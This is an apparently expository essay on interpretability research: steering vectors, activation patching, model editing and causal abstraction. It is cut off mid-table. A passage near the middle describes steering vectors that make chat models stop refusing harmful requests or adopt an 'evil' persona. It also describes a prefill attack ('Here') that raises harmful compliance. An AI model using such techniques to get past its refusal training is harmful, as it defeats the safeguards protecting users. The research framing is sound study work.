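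Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated their null space from states recorded on 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. They counted the directions in which the states varied appreciably and found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. Because 200 states can vary in at most 199 directions, at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have looked null regardless of how the model used them.

A direction that varies little can also matter a great deal. When Yavuz set 12 nearly constant neurons to zero, it had a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify whether their estimated null space matches the Jacobian's.

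The Jacobian also changes with the prompt. If it is (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on another, the null directions are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two prompts share none. A vector z is safe to add on every prompt only if it lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian, which is how Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that adding prompts does not narrow this shared space if they all depend on the same few dimensions, but they assume this in their illustration and do not measure it.

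Averaging the Jacobians does not solve the problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) construct a case where each matrix strongly stretches a few directions and barely stretches the rest, but which directions it stretches most varies at random. The average matrix stretches every direction equally, unlike any of the individual matrices. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel, so a direction can matter on every prompt but appear to have no effect on average.

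A model can use a direction even if the readout ignores it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the matrix that turns the final state into logits has an approximate null space, and that some neurons write almost exclusively to it. These neurons lengthen the state without directly changing the logits. Because the model normalises the state's length before computing the logits, this shrinks everything else in the state and makes the model less confident.

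### What a small difference between two vectors shows

A vector at right angles to v is not necessarily in the null space. In the three-number example, (0, 1, 0) is at right angles to (2, 0, 5) but raises the output by 1. The random additions in the first test may have had little effect because they were short. If v had a length of 5, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to it would give a steering vector with a cosine of 0.98 with v, so the two would be almost the same.

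Small changes to a model's activations also tend to have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space where this holds, although changes of the same size can matter at the boundaries. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that models resist changes more strongly in some directions than in others.

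Venkatesh and Kurapath tried larger additions, with the same length as v, when they compared next-token logits. The distances for formality were as follows.

| Change in the intervention | Distance in Qwen | Distance in Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From no steering to v | 43.7 | 119.1 |
| From v to v plus a vector at right angles | 40.9 | 64.4 |
| From v to a random vector | 57.8 | 136.6 |

If the added vector lay in the null space, the second row would be zero to first order. Across the five traits and two models, its values were 54% to 105% of those in the first row, so the added vectors often moved the logits nearly as far as the steering did.

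Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the distance in the second row is smaller than in the third. But the third change removes v as well as adding a new vector, so its distance should be larger even without a null space. If every direction had the same effect, the second distance would be about 1/√2, or 71%, of the third. Qwen's ratios were 67% to 73%. Llama's were lower, at 47% to 68%, mainly because v moved its logits further than the added vectors did.

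They suggest the random changes to the logits are incoherent and so leave the trait unaffected. This is plausible, but it means the two vectors produce similar trait scores but different outputs.

Even the trait scores sometimes differed. With 50 random directions per trait, the average size of d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten cases. In a separate test on prompts like those used to make the vectors, the values for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers, but noise would normally make d smaller, because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator of d.

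In the comparison of extraction methods, two ineffective vectors would also look equivalent. Each value of d compares text steered with one vector to text steered with the other, so it would be near zero if neither vector changed the trait. The sign of the direction of greatest variation is also arbitrary. Reversing it would change the cosine for sentiment from −0.54 to 0.54 and should reverse any first-order effect on the text. Ruling out two weak vectors would require comparing text steered with each vector to unsteered text, and trying the second vector in both directions.

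Only part of a steering vector is non-identifiable. Any steering vector is the sum of a part in the Jacobian's null space and a part orthogonal to that space, and the first-order effect determines the orthogonal part exactly. In the example, (2, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −5) are both (1, 1, 0) plus a vector with no effect, so someone who knew the Jacobian could recover (1, 1, 0) from either of them.

### Truthfulness edits at random heads

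The same question applies to the choice of where in the model to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an experiment that made the open model Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The original method chose the heads with probes, which are classifiers that predict from a head's output whether the answer in the prompt is true or false. It then added a difference-of-means vector to each chosen head. Wang and Veitch used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, and multiplied each truthfulness score by an informativeness score.

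The 16 heads chosen by the probes beat random sets of 16 heads by a wide margin (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness, which seems good evidence that the chosen heads encode it.

However, the probes and the edits both rely on differences between a head's states on true and false answers. A head with no clear difference gets a poor probe score and a noisy edit. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at any given set of heads by training it to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely.

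At the chosen heads, the optimised edit worked about as well as the same training without restricting the heads. But it often worked just as well at the random heads, including those where the original method had failed. Of 24 heads sampled and tested individually, 5 matched the unrestricted training, and none of those 5 had a high probe score.

The original edit is input-matched because it can use only a difference that true and false answers already produce at the head. The optimised edit is output-matched because any change that leads to truthful answers satisfies the training objective. Its success shows that later layers respond to what a head writes, which can be true of many heads because they all write to the same residual stream.

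Wang and Veitch attribute the original gap between chosen and random heads to weak edits and the choice of metric. The gap may still reflect a real difference in what the heads carry. Even with optimised edits, the chosen heads did slightly better than random ones on multiple-choice questions, though Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence of localisation either.

The single-head result also has a technical limitation. If o is the combined output of all the heads in a layer and W is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream, the edit adds

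(a · o) W b

The vector b is zero except at the chosen heads, but a, which sets the edit's strength on each token, can read from every head in the layer. An edit to a single head could therefore use information from the other 31. Edits succeeded at five heads, so a successful edit does not establish where truthfulness is located. But these results don't show that any of the five heads contains enough information on its own.

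### Rewriting facts in other layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found a similar mismatch for factual knowledge. They located facts with causal tracing, the noise-based patching method that Meng and colleagues used. They then used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect.

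They tested whether the tracing effect predicts an edit's success, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could reproduce correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

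ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within most layers. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success.

The clearest exception was a task they designed to resemble tracing, in which they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. On that task, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance in the success of ordinary fine-tuning, still far less than the choice of layer explained.

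Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where the model's states carry a fact on a given prompt, while editing is used to find where a change would best alter what the model expresses. Layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

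### Can control, does control, represents

One successful edit is enough to support the claim that a site can control the output. The site normally controls the output only if its own states differ between the prompts of interest and those differences affect the answer. For example, a head could write the same vector after true and false answers, and so contribute nothing to the model's normal choice between them, but editing that head could still change the output. Whether any prompt could put the site into its steered state is a separate question.

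*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests how specific such control is, using vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the right task vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, which would have looked like a success if judged by output alone, but three vectors constructed for comparison had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665, and a random one reached 0.175.

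A second test kept the task the same but swapped the output labels. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The effect of steering did not reverse to match them, and part of it stayed with the original label. If the vector had supplied an abstract signal for the correct answer, the later layers should have turned that signal into the new label.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem with a vector designed to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. The vector gave a larger boost to whichever of the correct and incorrect answers already had more probability. The label "correctness vector" therefore describes how the researchers made the vector better than it describes the vector's effect on the model.

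A site can also represent a concept without controlling the behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a variable may be readable from a model's states without affecting its outputs. A probe can succeed by using something correlated with the concept, so the direction that predicts a concept well need not be the one that changes the model most effectively, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out.

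Failed steering is also ambiguous. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that a concept can be present in a model in a form that a difference of means does not capture, in which case adding that difference as a steering vector has little effect.

Side effects can reveal that a vector combines several concepts. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) trained a small transformer on sequences generated by two independent hidden processes, so the correct belief about each was known exactly. Steering aimed to move the model's belief about the first process to a target, and the squared error without steering was 25.02. A direction for the first process alone reduced the error to 3.56, and one that mixed in half of the direction for the second process reduced it to 4.81. Both succeeded by this measure, but with the mixed direction, unwanted movement in the second belief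 rose from 0.037 to 0.079. The experiment also mixed the two beliefs in the estimate that guided the steering, so the direction may not account for the whole increase.

Identifying the direction for a single concept requires evidence or assumptions beyond the steered output. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Its method explains the difference between the model's activations for the two texts with as few concept changes as possible.

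They prove that this recovers the concepts' directions, up to order and scale. The proof assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, that the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, and that the changes are diverse enough that no two concepts always change together. If colour and texture changed together in every pair, for example, the method could not separate them. The proof concerns how the model encodes the concepts, so testing whether later computation uses those directions would still require an intervention.

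## Does it matter whether any input could produce the matched state?

A same-output set can contain states that real prompts produce and states that only an edit can create. The proportion of each depends on where in the network different runs converge. They could converge early, with different prompts leading to the same internal state, or late, with different states leading to the same output.

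In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts give different final states at the last token, with probability one over the random initial weights. They fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume. To rule out "zero everywhere", they construct weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making one attention head copy the first token at which the prompts differ. Training preserves the result because a step of gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

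A mapping from prompts to states is injective if no two prompts produce the same state. One can build models that break this rule, for instance by giving two tokens identical input vectors, but Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt exactly from one layer's states. At each position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the recorded state, then moves to the next position.

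*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the full next-token distribution. So if "the same output" means the same full distribution, at most one reachable final state produces a given output, and any other final state that produces it comes from an edit. Prompts share an output only when we compare something coarser, such as the top answer. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token prompts but only about 50,000 possible top answers, an average of about 50,000 prompts per answer.

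Both proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In 16-bit precision, GPT-2 small's residual stream could take at most 2^12,288 values at one position. There are roughly 2^16,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, so some would have to share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, which may be why the tests found no two prompts that share a state.

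### States that no prompt produces

A model with a limited context has a finite number of possible prompts, so prompts can reach only isolated points in its activation space, which is continuous if we ignore rounding. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely moves the residual stream to a state that no prompt produces exactly.

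The proof covers random steering vectors. It also covers difference-of-means vectors if each side has at least two prompts and the prompts vary enough in length and wording. With one prompt on each side, the vector could be h′ − h, and adding it to h would give h′ exactly. Someone could also choose a vector that produces another prompt's state at one position, but adding the same vector at the next position almost surely will not do so.

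"Vary enough" includes the condition that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side. Mishra and colleagues consider this realistic, but chat prompts usually begin and end with the same formatting tokens. The conclusion probably holds anyway, because a steered state is very unlikely to match one of finitely many natural states exactly. For the same reason, we learn little from the theorem about how unnatural a steered state is. Adding a millionth to one number in a natural state would almost surely make it unreachable too. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones, and their theorem does not cover rounding.

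They also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One steering vector stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and another gave them an "evil" persona. They tested each vector on ten prompts. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but it failed at the first token every time with steered states. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and running it gave an unsteered response.

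SIPIT searched only prompts of the same length, so the researchers also tried longer ones, placing between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, and the closest match came with no examples. This clearly shows that similar behaviour does not require similar states. It is weaker evidence that no prompt produces states close to the steered ones, because a long prefix also changes the states in many ways unrelated to refusal.

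### Being close to natural states

Exact reachability cannot explain why some interventions have more natural effects than others. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its states for each answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. They then moved the model's state from one day's average to another's, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through all seven.

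Probably no prompt produces any of the intermediate states on either path. But along the curve, the probability passed from each day to the next, while on the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), the outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's usual output distributions. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a similar idea into a model of steering by assuming that capabilities decline as a vector pushes states away from the region natural states occupy.

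Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the output. They chose a sequence of natural output distributions and searched for states that would produce it, so the comparison is output-matched. For weekdays, the resulting path fitted the natural curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Matching the probabilities of all seven days, not just the top answer, evidently brought the states closer to natural ones. But it also helped that the search was restricted to the 32 dimensions along which natural states vary most, and that the R² ignored departures in directions where the curve hardly varies.

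### Patches that mix two runs

Copying from a real donor does not guarantee a natural state either. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a site whose natural states fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. If the donor's state is (r, 0) and the recipient's is (0, r), copying only the first number gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that some patch that copies only some of the coordinates will leave the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinates. Copying both numbers would give a natural state at the site, but possibly one that never occurs in the recipient's context.

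They also measured three common methods: adding a mean difference, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. All three shifted the states away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift is harmless if it lies in the behavioural null space, or if the new state stays within the same decision boundary. Suppose a site holds two numbers that rise together, so that natural states include (1, 1) and (3, 3), and later layers use only the sign of the second number. Copying the second number of (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1). This state may never occur naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign of the second number has not changed.

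Other shifts produce the expected output through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in natural runs. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, a state belongs to class A if the activations of three units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn the B states into A states, the researchers add the difference between the class averages to them.

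| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, natural state 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, natural state 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either natural state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, natural state 1 plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, natural state 2 plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the edit to B's first state works only through unit 3, which no natural state activates. Someone who looked only at the class would conclude that the edit had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

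The same edit can also have a dormant effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score is unit 3's activation plus a context value, minus 1. When the context value is 0, the edited state counts as A, as intended. When it is 1, C scores 0.5 while A and B each score 0.25, so the output becomes C. No natural state gives C in that context. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

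### Keeping patched states natural

To reduce these shifts, Grant and colleagues use a training penalty called the counterfactual latent loss for methods that learn which directions to patch. For each patch, they find natural states that already have the intended combination of values, such as the recipient's colour with the donor's shape, and average them. The penalty grows as the patched state moves away from this average in distance or direction.

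In a Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to the natural distribution without making the patches less successful. The researchers also trained a small network on artificial data with ten classes and compared directions learned from behaviour alone with directions learned from the penalty alone. Patches succeeded at almost the same rate with both, 99.7% for the behavioural objective and 99.9% for the penalty, but the distance between the patched and natural distributions was 0.032 with the behavioural objective and 0.007 with the penalty. The directions learned from the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

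The penalty applies to harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, and the version that targets only the learned directions has been tried only on artificial data. The average it pushes states toward may also be unnatural. In the network with classes A and B, the average of the two natural A states has a total activation of 0, so the network would assign it to B.

### The dispute over dormant directions

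A hidden pathway is especially easy to create when researchers search for a single direction to patch. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, explains why with a small network. It turns an input x into the state (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries the input to the output. The value of h1 also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Changing h2 would affect the output, but h2 is 0 for every input.

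Let the recipient's input be 1 and the donor's be 5. Patching along a direction replaces the recipient's component in that direction with the donor's and leaves the rest of the recipient's state unchanged.

| Patch | Patched state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

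The last patch produces the donor's output without changing h3. The two runs differ in h1, and because the patched direction combines h1 and h2, the patch turns that difference into a change in h2, which does affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They trained two directions to carry the order of the names in the opening clause, and patched from sentences with the opposite order. One direction was in the residual stream after layer 8, and the other was among the 3,072 neurons of that layer's MLP. The MLP writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activations have no effect. In the residual stream, they counted a dimension as having no effect if the name mover heads cannot use it to compute where they attend.

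| Patch | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its part with no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its part with no effect | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect by itself, and patching the whole MLP did not produce the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. They found misleading directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the MLP learned anything about name order. The same mechanism could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where tracing had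 not located them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that testing a direction by removing its ineffective part would reject even h3 in the toy network. The direction for h3, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect.

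The formula for patching requires rescaling the remaining direction to length 1, which this calculation does not do. Rescaling restores the output to 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to weaken the effect further. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) leaves the same remainder, so it also gives 5. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network because the output depends on only one combination of the three numbers. It can be informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 numbers.

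Their more general objection is stronger. Natural states often vary in ways that don't affect later layers, as with h1, so a direction is not suspect merely because part of it has no effect. The toy network also shows that distance from natural states is not a reliable test of whether a patch is misleading. The natural states have the form (t, 0, t), and patching h3 alone produces a state 2.83 from the nearest one, while the misleading patch produces one only 2.45 away. The misleading patch can be identified because it activates h2, which is always 0 in natural runs. But this test depends on treating h1, h2 and h3 as the network's real parts, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the meaningful one.

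Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, because flipping 4.2% of answers is close to failure. The logit difference can halve when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute, so one direction that accounts for nearly half of the preference is significant.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they flipped 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. They therefore agree with Makelov and colleagues about which site matters, but the two groups disagree about whether the MLP direction is an illusion or a fact about how the network represents information. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, which would explain why patching all of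 it has no effect, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely given their result with random weights.

### Which claims need reachable states

A claim about what can control a model can be true even if no input could produce the states involved. If adding a vector stops a model from refusing harmful requests, anyone who can edit its activations can exploit this, whether or not a prompt could have the same effect. Researchers may even move activations away from their natural states on purpose, for instance to confirm that a direction has no effect.

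To show that users can make a model do something, researchers need a prompt that does it. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that starts the model's response with the word "Here". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 92.8% with the attack and 99.0% with steering. In a version with extra adversarial training, the attack never worked, but steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time. Other prompts might get past that training, but the success of steering is not evidence that they would.

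Requiring that some input could produce the exact patched state is too strict for claims about how a model normally works. Patching h3 alone creates a state that no input produces, yet it correctly identifies how the toy network passes on its input. Such a claim does require the patch to act through parts of the network that are active in ordinary runs, and to have the same effect in every context the claim covers. Researchers can check whether a patch activates units that are inactive in ordinary runs with the same answer, and whether patching the whole component has a similar effect.

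No choice of donor entirely removes the risk of creating a state that no input could produce. Copying the residual stream at every position guarantees a natural combination of activations, but the patch is then uninformative because it always reproduces the donor's output. Patches whose results aren't guaranteed nearly always mix two runs in a way that no prompt would. Evidence about normal operation therefore has to come partly from unedited runs, such as which names the name mover heads attend to in them.

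## Can causal abstraction tell apart algorithms with the same outputs?

Two algorithms are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, even if they reach it by different steps. Running them on more inputs will never distinguish them, but intervening might, because overwriting an intermediate step can affect one algorithm and not the other. Causal abstraction tests whether a network and a proposed algorithm respond the same way to corresponding interventions.

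Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the test with a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The input is four objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does:

(x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4)

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y1 records whether the first pair is equal, and Y2 records whether the second pair is equal. The algorithm then compares Y1 with Y2.

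### One interchange intervention

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network for this task by hand. Let each object be 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

u1 = max(0, x1 − x2), u2 = max(0, x2 − x1), u3 = max(0, x3 − x4), u4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

The sum p = u1 + u2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, and q = u3 + u4 is the same for the second. The later layers in effect compute

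score = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

and the answer is true if the score is 0 or less. The hypothesis is that u1 and u2 together play the role of Y1, while u3 and u4 play the role of Y2. To test the first half, we copy u1 and u2 from a donor run into a recipient run.

| Run | Input | First pair | Second pair | u1, u2 | u3, u4 | Score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | 0, 0, 0, 1 | equal | unequal | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | false |
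| Donor | 1, 0, 0, 0 | unequal | equal | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Recipient after the patch | 0, 0, 0, 1 | set to unequal | unequal | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1.98 | true |

We then make the same change to the algorithm. Setting Y1 to "unequal" in the recipient's run makes both pairs unequal, so the algorithm's answer also becomes true. The network and the algorithm therefore give the same answer, which neither original run gave.

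Interchange accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. If the donor and recipient are always the same input, the patch changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. With three shapes instead of two numbers, there are 81 inputs, so each variable has 6,561 pairs of recipient and donor. Taking Y1 and Y2 from two different donors gives 531,441 more combinations. Geiger and colleagues checked that a hand-built network for this version matches the algorithm on all of them.

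### Groups between one input and one output

To say what a patch should do, we need to know which value of Y1 each state stands for. We label each state with the value that the algorithm computes on the input that produced it. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) of u1 and u2 get the label "unequal", and (0, 0) gets "equal". The state (1, 1) gets no label, because no input produces it. If two inputs produced the same state but had different values of Y1, the labelling would be inconsistent and the hypothesis would fail.

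The reference in this test is therefore a group of states with the same label. It is wider than an input-matched reference because any member of the group should work. Unlike an output-matched reference, it depends on a property of the donor's input rather than on the donor's answer.

Patching u1 and u2 into the recipient above shows the difference. Of the 16 inputs, eight have the answer false. Four of these flip the recipient's answer and four do not, so "a donor whose answer is false" is an ambiguous cause. All eight inputs with an unequal first pair flip the recipient's answer, although their own answer is true in four cases and false in four. Fixing both Y1 and Y2 divides the inputs into four groups of four, with two groups for each answer.

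### Causal scrubbing and its blind spot

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing uses the same kind of group but only swaps states within it. If a site in a network that steers a mouse through a maze carries the position of the cheese, copying its state from another maze with the cheese in the same place should leave the mouse's moves unchanged, while copying it from a random maze should change them.

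For u1 and u2 in the equality network, we can calculate the result for each hypothesis about what the units carry.

| What the donor must share with the recipient | Answers that survive the patch |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 100% |
| The first object | 50% |
| The final answer | 50% |
| Nothing | 50% |

Only the first hypothesis does better than random donors. An interchange intervention is a stricter test because it also moves states between groups and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. A site that later layers don't use would pass scrubbing under every hypothesis in the table, since swaps there can't change the output, but it would fail the interchange test.

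Scrubbing uses a hypothesis only to sort inputs into groups, so it can't distinguish two hypotheses that sort them identically. For example, it can't tell whether the network subtracts the first two objects and checks for zero or looks the pair up in a table. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. The objection also applies to interchange accuracy, which depends only on the values of the variables, not on how the algorithm computes them.

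The test misses the most when the output is the only variable. Scrubbing then only swaps final states that give the same output, so every algorithm with the right outputs passes, regardless of how the network computes them. Proposing more intermediate variables and testing each one reduces this problem. For example, making the difference x1 − x2 a variable would separate subtraction from a lookup table. The tests still don't check what happens inside the smallest step.

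### An algorithm that passes for another

Even with intermediate variables, the result depends on how we are allowed to describe the network's state. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm for the equality task. It computes Y1 as before, but Y1 has no effect on anything. The algorithm computes the final answer A directly from all four objects and outputs A.

If we fix the sites in advance, the test easily distinguishes the two algorithms, because copying Y1 from a donor can change the first algorithm's answer but never the second's.

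Now suppose we can recode the state before patching. We replace the pair (Y1, A) with (Y1, Y2), where Y2 is true if Y1 and A are equal. This loses no information, because we can recover A by comparing Y1 with Y2. To patch Y1 in the new code, we copy the donor's Y1, keep the recipient's Y2, and translate back. The translation sets A to the answer the first algorithm would have given. The second algorithm now passes every test for being the first, although it still doesn't use its own Y1 to compute its answer.

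A linear recoding could not do this. With linear codes, a patch adds a vector to the recipient's state, and this vector depends only on the difference between donor and recipient. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and consider two patches:

- Recipient (Y1, A) = (1, 0), donor (0, 0). The first algorithm requires A to rise from 0 to 1.
- Recipient (1, 1), donor (0, 1). The first algorithm requires A to fall from 1 to 0.

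The difference between donor and recipient is (−1, 0) in both cases, so a linear patch adds the same vector each time and can't raise A in one case while lowering it in the other.

### Distributed alignment search

Recoding is hard to avoid because trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons. When researchers trained a network on the equality task, they found no neurons that matched Y1 and Y2, but they did find a match after rotating the activation space. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by training an alignment map, a one-to-one function that turns a state into new coordinates. The researcher reserves some of these coordinates for each variable.

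1. Run the network on a recipient and a donor, and apply the map to both states.
2. Replace the recipient's coordinates for one variable with the donor's.
3. Apply the map in reverse to get an ordinary state, and let the network finish its computation from there.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same intervention, and adjust the map to reduce the error.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The copied values are input-matched, because they come from an actual donor. But training selects the map by its effect on the output, so it doesn't distinguish between maps that produce the required answers. How much we can learn about the network from the result depends on how many maps could have produced those answers.

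### Any algorithm fits any network

With no limit on the map, a suitable one always exists under fairly mild conditions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this from five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Distinct inputs produce distinct states at every layer. The injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues supports this for transformers.
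- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it, without a tie for first place.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it already agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Given these, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, with perfect interchange accuracy.

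The proof constructs the map layer by layer. For each layer, it first assigns coordinates to the states that can occur before anyone patches that layer. These states are countable and the real numbers are not, so the map can give every state a different number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate would then be enough to identify the run the state came from, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

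A patch produces a list with the donor's serial number in one place and the recipient's in the others. If no unpatched state has this list, the map can assign it to any unused state. The serial numbers determine what the algorithm would answer after the intervention, so the map assigns the list to an unused state that leads to that answer. There are always enough such states, because if an answer ranks clearly first in one state, it also does in every state in a small region around it. That region contains uncountably many states, while the patches produce only countably many lists.

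This last step works because same-output sets are large. The donor's serial number comes from a real input, but the state the later layers receive is an arbitrary member of the set for the required answer. The recoding of Y1 and A did the same on a small scale.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem for physical systems, arguing that almost anything would implement almost any computation if every mapping between states were allowed. A common reply was that the system must also have the right causal structure. The theorem suggests that this requirement adds little if the mapping is unrestricted.

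### What trained maps achieve

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity, from linear ones to reversible neural networks with several layers.

Their most direct test used two algorithms for the same function. Let P, Q and R record whether each of three pairs of objects is equal. The function is

(P and Q) or (Q and R) = Q and (P or R)

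An algorithm based on the left side has the variables "P and Q" and "Q and R", while one based on the right side has "Q" and "P or R". Suppose only Q is true in the recipient and only P is true in the donor, so the answer is false for both. Copying "P or R" from the donor to the recipient makes the right-hand algorithm answer true. Copying either or both variables of the left-hand algorithm leaves its answer false.

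The researchers trained one network to hold the left-hand variables in its second layer and another to hold the right-hand ones. Here are the approximate interchange accuracies for that layer.

| Network trained to use | Map | Left-hand algorithm | Right-hand algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-hand algorithm | linear | 100% | 75% |
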